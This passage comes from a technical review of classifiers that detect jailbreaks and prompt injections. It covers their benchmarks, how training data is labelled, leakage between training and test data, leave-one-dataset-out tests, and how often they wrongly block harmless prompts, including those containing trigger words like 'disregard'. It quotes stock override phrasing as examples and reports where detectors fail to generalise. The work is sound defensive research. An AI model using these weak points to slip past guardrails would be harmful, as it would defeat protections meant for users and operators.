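Vaishnava and Ashwina fine-tune the encoder, freeze it, and then train decision trees on the classification token's vector. Vaishnava uses a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees, and Ashwina uses XGBoost, which builds each tree to correct the errors of the previous ones. Datta and Rajasekar hoped the trees would make the classifications easier to interpret by revealing which of the vector's numbers mattered. This helps only a little, because the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

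Raudra is a multi-task model, meaning it learns several labels at once with a shared encoder. It has separate weighted averages and deep heads for jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a prompt can score highly on either or both.

| Design | Recall on JavelinBench | FPR on JavelinBench | Recall on ToxicChat | Accuracy on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharanga | 83.8% | 9.1% | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| Mahendra | 91.7% | 4.4% | 98.0% | 84.8% |
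| Vaishnava | 72.6% | 5.7% | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| Ashwina | 72.2% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 79.2% |
| Raudra | 91.3% | 1.9% | 96.6% | 82.4% |

JavelinBench is the company's own set of difficult cases, ToxicChat contains real user conversations with about 200 jailbreaks, and BIPIA tests for instructions hidden in other text. The tree-based heads missed far more attacks than the others on JavelinBench and ToxicChat. Mahendra and Raudra did best on those two, but the baseline beat them both on BIPIA, which has only 125 prompts.

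The elaborate heads don't deserve all the credit. Mahendra changes the pooling, the head and the loss together, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. The encoder also mattered a great deal. When Datta and Rajasekar put the plain Sharanga head on EuroBERT, a 610-million-parameter multilingual encoder, its recall on ToxicChat rose from 75.0% to 94.6%, closing most of the gap with Mahendra. The tests also don't show whether Raudra can distinguish jailbreaks from injections, because most of the benchmarks don't separate the two and the paper merges them into one "malicious" class.

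Developers have since added more outputs to this kind of model. A 68-million-parameter classifier from Sheltron, built on Ettin, returns 22 logits that cover the basic verdict, the channel an attack came through, and the attack's objective and technique.

### What counts as an attack?

Training pushes the classifier to match its labels, whatever definition of a jailbreak they follow. One prompt in WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, asks for help translating a historical novel and ends by telling the model to override all previous requests. The benchmark labels it a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar call this an error because the prompt's purpose is academic, but the label is correct under Meta's definition for Prompt Guard 2 because the text explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Two developers could therefore train on prompts like this one with opposite labels, and both would be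 following their own rules correctly.

Developers also disagree about how to label jailbreaks that fail. Some datasets record whether the main model complied, so a developer could label only successful attempts as malicious. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers to find jailbreaks and sells the data, calls it "unsound" to label failed attempts as benign, because the prompt still contains harmful content that a guardrail should flag. It made this argument while adapting a benchmark to test SusFactor, its 560-million-parameter encoder classifier. It left failed jailbreaks out of that test, using only successful ones as attacks and harmless requests as negatives.

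0DIN understandably favours a broad definition, but there is a better argument for it than the one 0DIN gives. If labels depended on whether a prompt succeeded, the classifier would have to give the same text two different scores when the prompt worked on one model and another refused it. The labels would also go out of date whenever the operator replaced the main model.

It is also hard to judge whether a jailbreak attempt succeeded. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT-family classifiers to recognise harmful answers, a different task that requires the same judgement. They collected about 563,000 answers from 16 language models and had seven automated judges vote on each. The judges' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was about 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Keeping only the answers that all seven judges labelled "safe"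 or at least five labelled "harmful" raised kappa to about 0.81, but discarded 45% of the data, including the ambiguous cases that a classifier will meet in use.

An order to ignore the text above and say hello has no harmful content, so 0DIN's reason for flagging a prompt, that "it still contains harmful content", doesn't apply, whether or not the order works. A developer who wants to catch such prompts needs to label the attempted override itself, but the classifier will then block some prompts that the main model would have handled safely.

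### Where the prompts come from

A classifier can learn only the kinds of attack in its training data, and even a small source of examples can greatly affect how many attacks it catches. 0DIN trained SusFactor on 68,935 prompts, including 3,426 from its own collection of reported attacks. When 0DIN trained it without those 3,426, the share of attacks that got past the classifier on 0DIN's adapted benchmark rose from 12.1% to 77.5%. Part of this rise came from lower scores overall, since false positives at the same threshold also fell from 9% to 1%. But AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.733, so the classifier had also become worse at separating attacks from harmless prompts. 0DIN sells the collection, so it has a commercial interest in this result, and nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment without that data.

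Harmless training prompts need to be chosen as carefully as the attacks. Li and Liu drew many of theirs from instruction datasets such as Alpaca, while 0DIN took 24,996 from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Instruction datasets are tidy, but real users paste in code, make typos and write half-finished requests. If the attacks are long and messy while the harmless prompts are short and neat, the classifier can get a low loss just by learning the style of each dataset.

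Random harmless prompts are also mostly too easy to classify. Training on a question about chocolate does little to help the classifier recognize that a question about how to ignore a compiler warning is harmless. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble attacks. 0DIN included 25,000 of them from the public dataset WildJailbreak, more than its total number of attacks, and gave the smaller attack class extra weight in the loss to compensate. Javelin had people write borderline prompts of the kind that existing guardrails wrongly flag.

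Li and Liu automated the process. They first trained a classifier on their basic data, then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They asked GPT-4o-mini to write 1,000 harmless sentences, each using one to three of these tokens chosen at random, and had a language model check them. They then added the sentences to the data and retrained the classifier from scratch. PangolinGuard probably wasn't trained on these sentences, because the number of steps in its training log matches a dataset of 76,755 prompts, the size of Li and Liu's data before they were added.

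This method targets mistakes the classifier actually makes, but it finds only biases that single tokens trigger and would miss a tendency to flag all long role-play requests. The generated sentences also resemble those in NotInject, Li and Liu's own test for false alarms. They chose NotInject's trigger words differently but used the same generator, instructions and one-, two- and three-word pattern. A classifier trained this way may do well on NotInject partly because it has learned what GPT-4o-mini's harmless sentences look like.

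### Leakage between paraphrases

A test score is supposed to estimate how well a classifier handles prompts that weren't in its training data. Leakage makes this estimate unreliable by letting information about the test prompts into the training data. This happens when the same prompt appears in both sets, but paraphrases cause much the same problem, and jailbreak datasets contain many paraphrases. People copy a successful prompt, change a few words and post it again, and automated tools can produce hundreds of versions.

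Suppose a dataset contains five versions of each jailbreak, and a developer assigns each prompt to the training set with 80% probability and to the test set otherwise. A test prompt has no other version in the training set only if all four land in the test set, which has a probability of $0.2^4=0.0016$. So about 99.8% of test prompts have another version in the training set. The classifier can recognise these prompts without having learned anything that would help it detect a new jailbreak, which inflates its test score.

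Removing exact duplicates doesn't prevent this leakage. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) checked their random split of nine jailbreak sources for duplicates using MD5 hashes. These are short fingerprints that change if a single character does, so the check misses paraphrases. On this split, their best word-frequency classifier came within one percentage point of the F1 of a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model. When they trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five, none of the word-frequency classifiers reached an F1 of 0.43. Leakage can't explain all of that drop, because the second test also changed what counted as an attack. The held-out sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist largely of plain harmful requests.

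*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) isolates the effect more clearly, though it studies classifiers that recognise malicious software from images of its code. Removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points on the four datasets with substantial leakage and made no measurable difference on the two with little or none. Adding duplicates of the training images back didn't restore the higher scores, so the smaller training sets didn't cause the drop. The figures may not apply to prompts, but an error of that size would be enough to reverse the ranking of many published detectors.

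The remedy is to group all versions of a prompt into a family and assign each whole family to either training or testing. *Not Safe for All* (2026), a study of safety filters for image generators, does this with prompts in different dialects, keeping each original and its five paraphrases together. Jeon and colleagues group by question, because each of their questions appears with answers from up to 16 models and under several attack techniques.

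Jailbreak prompts are harder to group into families because a typical one combines a template, such as a story about a character without rules, with a forbidden question. Splitting the prompts by only one of these leaves the other shared between the training and test sets. To test on both new templates and new questions, a developer has to discard every prompt that pairs a training template with a test question, or a test template with a training question. For example, 10 templates and 100 questions make 1,000 possible prompts. Using 8 templates and 80 questions for training gives 640 training prompts, and the remaining 2 templates and 20 questions give 40 test prompts. The other 320 are discarded.

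Public datasets often don't record which prompts are related, so the developer has to look for similar text. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026) describes an audit with two checks. The first counts the test prompts that share any run of 13 words with the training data. The second converts each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning, finds the closest training prompt and counts the pairs whose similarity exceeds 0.70 or 0.85. The first check can miss a thorough rewording. The second can flag prompts that only share a subject, so it helps to read some of the matches. Hard negatives and other synthetic prompts need the same checks. If a developer generates paraphrases before splitting the data, a random split will scatter them across the training and test sets.

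Testing a classifier on a family of attacks left out of its training can still be too easy. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), researchers trained a detector called AdvGuard on all but one family of attacks that try to extract an application's hidden instructions, then tested it on the missing family. Across four such tests, its average recall was 99.98%, with no false positives. The detector may be good, but the families all pursue the same goal, and the harmless prompts in training and testing came from one pool. A detector could therefore do well by learning what that pool looks like and flagging everything else. Leaving out entire datasets, including their harmless prompts, prevents this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a recent evaluation that does so, and also removes duplicates across datasets and uses a single threshold fixed at a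 low false-positive rate.

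## What does a test score of 98 or 99 per cent show?

Near-perfect scores are common on the model cards of ModernBERT classifiers. jsayyar04's *modernbert-jailbreak-guard*, a fine-tuned ModernBERT-base on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, caught 138 of the 139 jailbreaks in its test and flagged 3 of the 123 harmless prompts, for a recall of 99.3% and an FPR of 2.4%. darrayes reports a perfect F1 of 1.0 for *ModernBERT-domain-classifier*, and describes it as both "a highly reliable solution" and "just a POC model" (proof of concept). itsVentie reports an accuracy of 98.2% and a recall of 98.5% for *Nano-Guard Classifier v1* on the developer's own two datasets.

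In all three cases, the developer ran the test on prompts from their own split of a dataset. Such scores are open to doubt because the tests may be too small and the test prompts may be too similar to the training prompts.

### Sampling error is the smaller problem

With 139 attacks, one miss more or less changes recall by 0.7 percentage points, so luck plays some part. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

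$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is 138/139, $n$ is 139 and $z$ is 1.96. The interval for recall runs from about 96.0% to 99.9%, so even the lower end is good.

The false positive rate is less certain. Three false alarms in 123 harmless prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 6.9%. A service that receives 10,000 harmless prompts a day could therefore block between about 80 and 690 of them.

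The card for *modernbert-jailbreak-guard* is also somewhat unclear about which version of the model produced the score. The developer tested the model on the same 262 prompts after each of four training epochs. The headline figures match the first epoch, but a separate entry on the page gives an accuracy of 99.6%, which matches the fourth. The difference hardly matters in practice, because both versions missed one attack, and the first raised three false alarms while the fourth raised none.

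A bigger test would narrow these intervals, but the formula assumes that future prompts are random draws from the same source as the test prompts. With a million test prompts from one dataset, a developer would know the classifier's recall on that dataset almost exactly but would still not know its recall on prompts from other sources.

The dataset behind *modernbert-jailbreak-guard* has 1,044 training prompts. According to the card, the jailbreak prompts are well-known attack templates and role-play scripts, and the rest are ordinary conversation. A classifier could separate those two groups quite well by their style. darrayes reports a perfect F1, reached in the second epoch of training. The training log shows 33 steps per epoch with 32 prompts in each, so there were at most 1,056 training prompts. A score like this may mean only that the dataset is easy to classify.

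### Leaving out a whole dataset

In a study first released in February 2026, Fomin, who works at the security vendor Zenity, measured how much this kind of testing overstates a detector's performance. The study combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The harmless prompts include work emails from Enron and general instructions for chatbots.

The detector is a logistic-regression probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's text-generating models. Fomin tested it in two ways.

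The usual method, five-fold cross-validation, splits all the prompts at random into five parts. The classifier trains on four parts and is tested on the fifth, and this is repeated until each part has been the test set. Every test prompt therefore comes from a dataset that also supplied training prompts.

The stricter method is leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, which trains a classifier on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two very similar datasets for this purpose, so there were 17 rounds.

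The probe's AUC was 0.996 with cross-validation but 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The share of prompt pairs it ranked in the wrong order therefore rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

Fomin repeated the comparison with three other models.

| Model supplying the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
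| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gap as 8.0 to 16.5 points. (The rounded AUCs for the smallest model imply 16.9, so one of these figures may be a mistake.) The ranking of the models also changed. Both Qwen probes scored slightly higher than the Llama probe on the ordinary test but far lower on unfamiliar datasets. A developer who chose between these probes by cross-validation would not have seen this reversal.

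The fall in AUC probably overstates the loss of ranking ability a little. The AUC of 0.912 was calculated from the pooled scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 from one may correspond to 0.6 from another. Fomin found that the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets, which suggests that the scales differ. But an operator who has to fix a threshold before seeing the traffic would have the same problem.

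The averages also hide large differences between datasets. One dataset, known by its creator's username, jayavibhav, is half attacks and half harmless prompts. The Llama probe classified 94.5% of its prompts correctly when the training data included other prompts from the dataset, and 69.1% when it didn't. Guessing would get 50%. On a dataset called safeguard, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. (The two figures for each dataset come from different samples of it, so small differences mean little.)

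Harmless prompts suffered too. With the Enron emails in training, the probe flagged 0.8% of the test emails. Without them, it flagged 17.4%.

Which datasets a probe fails on also depends on the model. InjecAgent contains attacks planted in the output of software tools. When it was left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of these attacks and the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

### How a probe can learn the source

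Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless prompts. If every Enron email in the training data is harmless, anything typical of Enron emails, such as their headers, predicts the label perfectly. The cue still works on the Enron emails in a random test set, so cross-validation can't reveal the problem.

A classifier could reach about 90% accuracy on the benchmark without being able to tell an attack from a harmless prompt within a dataset. It would only need to recognize which dataset each prompt came from and guess that dataset's more common label. That guess would be right for every prompt in the 11 single-label datasets and for about 95% of prompts in BIPIA, the largest dataset, which is nearly all attacks.

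Fomin then checked whether a prompt's source is easy to recognise. A second logistic regression, trained to predict which dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Its input was the output of a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations as input, accuracy was 89.1%.

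This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the attack probe used it. To look for signs of use, Fomin trained an attack classifier on the autoencoder features and compared the weight of each feature with and without each dataset. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight with dataset $i$ left out, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

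A retention near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is left out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, because at least half of its weight then depends on a single dataset. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The cut-off is arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.3 reduces the Llama share from 28% to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

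Six of the 14 Llama features were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on harmless prompts, so they would have looked like sound evidence of an attack. One of them lost 97% of its weight without the jayavibhav dataset.

Fomin writes of these shortcuts, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap". Deleting all 14 features hardly changed the results on unfamiliar datasets. The average AUC on the datasets with both labels went from 0.867 to 0.866. This doesn't rule out shortcuts as a cause, because the autoencoder has 131,072 features, and Fomin suggests that others carry the same information and make up for the missing ones.

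Single-label datasets can't fully explain the gaps. The jayavibhav dataset has an even mix of labels and one of the largest gaps. Fomin still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points across the datasets with both labels, excluding BIPIA.

Another likely cause is that the datasets define an attack differently. A probe that learns one definition will look wrong on a dataset that follows another, even if it never uses the source as a shortcut. But the type of attack doesn't fully explain the differences in scores between datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of harmful requests, yet the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was left out of training.

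### Seven remedies that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard methods for training on data from several sources without depending on any single source, six on Llama and the last one in the table on Gemma.

| Remedy | Change with datasets left out, in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise representations from which a second network can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
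| Weight each prompt by the inverse of its dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight each prompt by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these remedies comes near to closing a gap of 8 points or more. Balancing the labels was unlikely to help, because the original probe already did it. The first remedy also gave unstable results from run to run, and Fomin doesn't rule out better settings.

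The failure of the second remedy is the most informative because it suggests that the information that identifies a dataset overlaps with the information that identifies an attack. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference (−0.02 points on average), so the remedy's loss of 1.75 points came from the particular directions it removed. The remedy raised recall by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The overlap makes sense if, for example, one dataset contains most of the attacks that use a particular technique. The technique then identifies the dataset and is also a good reason to flag the prompt.

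All seven remedies rearrange the same data. A developer could instead add harmless prompts in the same format as each set of attacks, so that the format no longer predicts the label, though Fomin didn't test this.

### What happens to released text classifiers

Fomin also ran several published detectors that read only the text, including three encoders from the DeBERTa family. Meta's 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.4% of the harmless prompts, but it caught 48.5% of the jailbreaks. When Fomin set the Llama probe's threshold so that it also flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts, the probe caught 20.4% of the jailbreaks.

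Prompt Guard 2 was therefore the better jailbreak detector at that setting. It also caught more indirect injections (attacks hidden in material such as emails), with 37.3% against the probe's 20.5%. Fomin claims in the introduction that the probe leads on indirect attacks at matched FPRs. That holds against Llama Guard at an FPR of 3%, but not against Prompt Guard 2 in these figures. The comparison isn't quite even, because the probe wasn't trained on the dataset under test, while Meta doesn't disclose enough about its training data to rule out an overlap.

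The other two encoders, from the companies ProtectAI and deepset, both start from DeBERTaV3-base and fail in opposite directions.

| | ProtectAI v2 | deepset v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks caught | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| Indirect injections caught | 8.0% | Over 99.9% |
| Harmful requests caught | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 4.2% | 82.4% |

ProtectAI's model catches most jailbreaks but very few indirect injections. It flags none of the harmful requests, which isn't really a fault, since ProtectAI built it to detect injections and these requests contain no trick. The deepset model flags almost every prompt, harmless or not, so it would look like the best of the three detectors on a test set made up only of attacks.

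*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which is unrelated to the calibration work by Liu and colleagues, gives further evidence that a score may reflect the test more than the detector. It tests 15 released detectors, several of them based on ModernBERT, on prompt injections in documents and tool outputs, not on jailbreaks. The three benchmarks were BIPIA, AgentDojo, and τ-bench (a simulation of customer-service agents) with planted attacks from InjecAgent. Liu set each detector's threshold separately on each benchmark to give an FPR of 1%.

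The detectors' ranking on one benchmark poorly predicted their ranking on another. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo it was 0.01, so a detector that beat another on BIPIA had about a 50% chance of also beating it on AgentDojo. Between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, it was 0.28. Qualifire's Sentinel, which appears from its size to use ModernBERT-large, caught 61.1% of the attacks on AgentDojo, 21.9% on τ-bench and 4.6% on BIPIA.

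PIGuard had the most extreme results, catching 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. It gave the same scores as Li and Liu's InjecGuard on every input Liu tried, so the two appear to be the same model. Liu searched its published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks that BIPIA sets aside for training. The 95.1% comes only from BIPIA's test attacks, none of which were in the training data, so this was an ordinary train-test split. PIGuard did well because the test attacks had the same origin as the training attacks and appeared in the same kinds of email and table. Any BIPIA score for PangolinGuard probably needs the same caution, since Carpintero trained it on the InjecGuard data.

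Training on the wording of an attack helped much less than training on the format in which it appears. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short standalone prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the cases whose attack was in its training data and 55.8% of the others. A detector from Horizon-Labs caught the most attacks on both agent benchmarks, at 82.2% and 100%. Horizon-Labs had trained it on structured tool outputs with planted instructions, though Liu found no material from either benchmark in its five training datasets that contain agent or tool-output attacks.

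Prompt Guard 2 shows how much one model's score can vary with the test and the tester.

| Who ran the test | Attacks | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Private English jailbreak test | 97.5% | 1% |
| Fomin | Jailbreaks from public datasets | 48.5% | 0.4% |
| Liu | Injections on AgentDojo | 69.4% | 1% |
| Liu | Injections on τ-bench | 57.9% | 1% |
| Liu | Injections on BIPIA | 10.4% | 1% |

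Some of this variation arises because Meta's target is narrow, and many BIPIA attacks contain no explicit order to override anything. Fomin also uses a lower false-positive rate, which reduces recall somewhat. Still, nobody could have predicted the lower figures from the 97.5%.

### The missing test on fine-tuned encoders

Fomin measured the gap of 8.0 to 16.5 points on probes, and it may be different for a fine-tuned encoder. A probe fits one weight to each of a few thousand fixed numbers, while fine-tuning can change every parameter in the encoder. This could help the encoder learn what attacks have in common, or the quirks of each dataset. There seems to be no published leave-one-dataset-out test of any fine-tuned encoder, including ModernBERT.

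The closest test is by Majhi and colleagues, who evaluated DeBERTaV3 as well as the word-frequency classifiers on five held-out sources. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. DeBERTaV3's recall was 95.5% on their random split and 47.9% on the held-out sources, and its F1 fell from 0.963 to 0.645.

That fall is much larger than the ones Fomin found, but part of it again comes from the plain harmful requests in the held-out sources. The test set also has 3,196 attacks and only 100 harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. The precision of 98.8% also looks high because there are so few harmless prompts. DeBERTaV3 missed more than half of the attacks, and its precision, recall and accuracy together imply that it also flagged about 19% of the harmless prompts,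 compared with roughly 3.5% on the random split.

The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Majhi and colleagues don't make clear which data they used to train the models. They say in their discussion that they fitted the LoRA models on the random split, which includes all nine sources, and they report an F1 of 0.997 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on the five test sources. Their main table lists 0.795 for the same model. The lower figure makes sense if they trained that model on only four sources, in which case they probably did the same for DeBERTaV3, but they should have said so clearly.

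*Confidently Wrong* tests three released encoders, ProtectAI v2 and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. It sets each model's threshold for an FPR of about 1% on one dataset, then keeps that threshold fixed. Across five test conditions, the share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. This measures what an operator would experience after choosing a threshold on a familiar benchmark. It isn't a leave-one-dataset-out test, because the author didn't train the models and couldn't control which datasets they were trained on. Other studies, such as *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), leave out a type of jailbreak instead of a dataset.

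In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) held out whole datasets when testing their own detector, but they treat it as a black box and don't say whether it contains an encoder. In ordinary cross-validation on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, its F1 was 98.7%. About 73% of those prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 84.4%. Goehausen and Sousa give the results for the held-out datasets only in a chart, though they mention in the text that one dataset's score was far below the average, which they attribute to its role-play structure.

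They also shuffled the correct labels and found that the detector's existing verdicts then scored no better than chance. They take this as evidence against leakage, but any set of verdicts would do equally badly against random labels, even if the detector had only recognised which dataset each prompt came from. Because the check can't fail, it gives no further support to the 98.7% score.

Fomin notes that leave-one-dataset-out testing could be too expensive with fine-tuning, because it requires training a new classifier for every dataset. That is a weak reason to skip the test for a model as small as ModernBERT. If one training run costs under a dollar, as Carpintero says, training 17 classifiers would cost less than $17.

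## Why do classifiers block harmless prompts?

Words such as "ignore", "disregard" and "override" are common in attacks, so a classifier can get a low training loss by learning these words without learning what the writer wants. Suppose "disregard" appears in 30% of the attacks in the training data and 0.1% of the harmless prompts. If there are equal numbers of each, a training prompt with that word is 300 times as likely to be an attack as to be harmless, so a high score is reasonable. Now suppose the classifier is used at a company whose staff discuss prompt security, and the word appears in 10% of their harmless prompts. The word is then only three times as common in attacks, but the classifier still scores prompts as if the ratio were 300. As a result, it flags harmless prompts that resemble attacks, which is called over-blocking or, in many papers, over-defence.

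Shire and Kim trained a word-frequency classifier that gives each word and two-word phrase a single weight, so anyone can look up what it learned. Some of the largest weights towards "attack" are on "tool" (5.9), "internal" (5.8), "disregard" (5.2) and "system" (5.1). The classifier gives a score of 0.72 to a question about why a certain attack phrase is risky in a legal research tool, and 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt (an application's standing instructions to its model) that resists hijacking. Neither prompt tries to override anything. The largest weights of all are on everyday words such as "and", "the" and "you", which suggests that the classifier also learned differences in style between its sources.

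An encoder such as ModernBERT can avoid this, because attention lets the vector for "disregard" depend on the rest of the prompt. But if the word alone is enough to predict the training labels, training does little to make the encoder use the context. An encoder has no fixed weight for each word that we could inspect, so the evidence that encoders rely on single words comes from tests on harmless prompts that contain suspicious ones.

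### NotInject and its trigger words

Li and Liu's NotInject test consists of 339 harmless prompts built around words associated with attacks, so every flag is a false alarm. A third of the prompts contain one of these trigger words, a third contain two and a third contain three.

To fix this, Li and Liu retrain their classifier on harmless sentences that contain the tokens it wrongly flagged, so that those words appear under both labels. In the invented example, if the new sentences raised the frequency of "disregard" among harmless prompts from 0.1% to 5%, the ratio would fall from 300 to 6, and a high score would require other evidence.

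*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026) reports tests of five prompt guards on the 113 NotInject prompts that each contain three trigger words, on the same prompts with those words removed, and on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Guard | Ordinary prompts flagged | Three trigger words | Trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
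| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single inserted trigger token raises false refusals by up to 50%, and the main text gives a range of 40 to 50%. The paper's results don't support this as a general finding. Only ProtectAI's and Lakera's guards had rises that large, and those were on prompts with three trigger words each. The ordinary prompts used for comparison were also a separate set, so they differed from the NotInject prompts in more than their trigger words. About three-quarters of them came from PINT, a benchmark Lakera made, which may have helped Lakera's guard reach its low false refusal rate of 9.1% on them.

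The removal test is better evidence because the rest of each prompt stays the same. ProtectAI's rate fell by 30 percentage points, so more than half of its false alarms on these prompts depended on the trigger words. Prompt Guard 2 went from about 13 false alarms to 2. Lakera's guard still flagged 47.7% of the prompts without their trigger words, five times its rate on ordinary prompts, so something else about them must matter too, possibly their subject or the way GPT-4o-mini writes. The FMOPS and deepset models flag about two-thirds of ordinary prompts, which is a much bigger problem than sensitivity to trigger words.

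The same paper also tests language models fine-tuned to resist injections with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The researchers asked these models whether each prompt was an injection and counted a "yes" as a refusal. The false alarm rate rose most for a Llama 3 model with SecAlign, from 0% on ordinary prompts to 15.9% on the trigger prompts. A Mistral model with SecAlign flagged none of the trigger prompts. The paper describes control prompts with a random technical term in place of the trigger word, but its results tables don't include them.

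The paper's 90% refusal rate also comes from a fine-tuned language model, not a classifier. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. However, the second question was in a separate section labelled "input", and StruQ trains models to give instructions priority over data, so some of those failures may be intended behaviour. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral with SecAlign failed on 89.6% of second questions even though both questions were in the same section.

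Guards that look for harmful content produce far fewer false positives on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested eight generative guards on it, including their own. On the prompts with three trigger words, the false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 10.6%. The rate for IBM's Granite Guardian rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 5.3% with two and 10.6% with three.

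Those guards are content filters, which have no reason to treat "disregard" as a sign of danger, so this doesn't mean they understand intent better. They have trigger words of their own. Lek and colleagues also used PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of those, compared with 2.7% of the three-trigger prompts in NotInject. A guard's false alarms seem to cluster around the vocabulary of what its developers trained it to catch.

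### PIDS-Bench and prompts about security

Prompts that GPT-4o-mini writes around a trigger word may not resemble what real users type. Shire and Kim point out that Li and Liu themselves warned that NotInject might understate false alarms on more realistic prompts. PIDS-Bench therefore includes prompts from public collections.

Shire and Kim trained three classifiers on 27,093 prompts: the word-frequency model, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and DeBERTaV3-base. They trained each one five times with different random seeds, which change the starting values and the order of the training data. They also tested four released detectors without retraining them. None of the seven is a ModernBERT model, and all the prompts are single messages in English.

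The over-blocking test has 1,472 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 of them from three public collections, filtering for subjects such as security, system prompts and model behaviour rather than choosing prompts that a detector had flagged. Of those 872, 664 come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The remaining 600 prompts in the test were created for the benchmark and fall into eight groups, including security lessons, analyses of attacks, harmless role-play and technical documentation.

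Mislabelled attacks could inflate the false-positive rate, so Shire and Kim checked a sample of 200 prompts. One annotator judged 197 of them harmless. A second, who couldn't see those labels, agreed on whether each prompt was harmless in all but one case. Both annotators were members of the project, but an error rate of about 1.5% is far too small to explain the results.

| Detector | F1 on the main test | FPR, public-corpus prompts | FPR, prompts written for the test |
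|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Word frequencies, trained on PIDS-Bench | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

The DeBERTaV3 classifier flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts on the main test, but nearly a third of the security-related prompts from public collections. Three quite different designs had this problem after training on the same data, so a ModernBERT classifier trained on that data would probably have it too. Datta and Rajasekar's ModernBERT classifiers flagged only 1.9% to 9.1% of the harmless prompts in JavelinBench, but that is their company's own test, and its prompts differ from the security-related ones.

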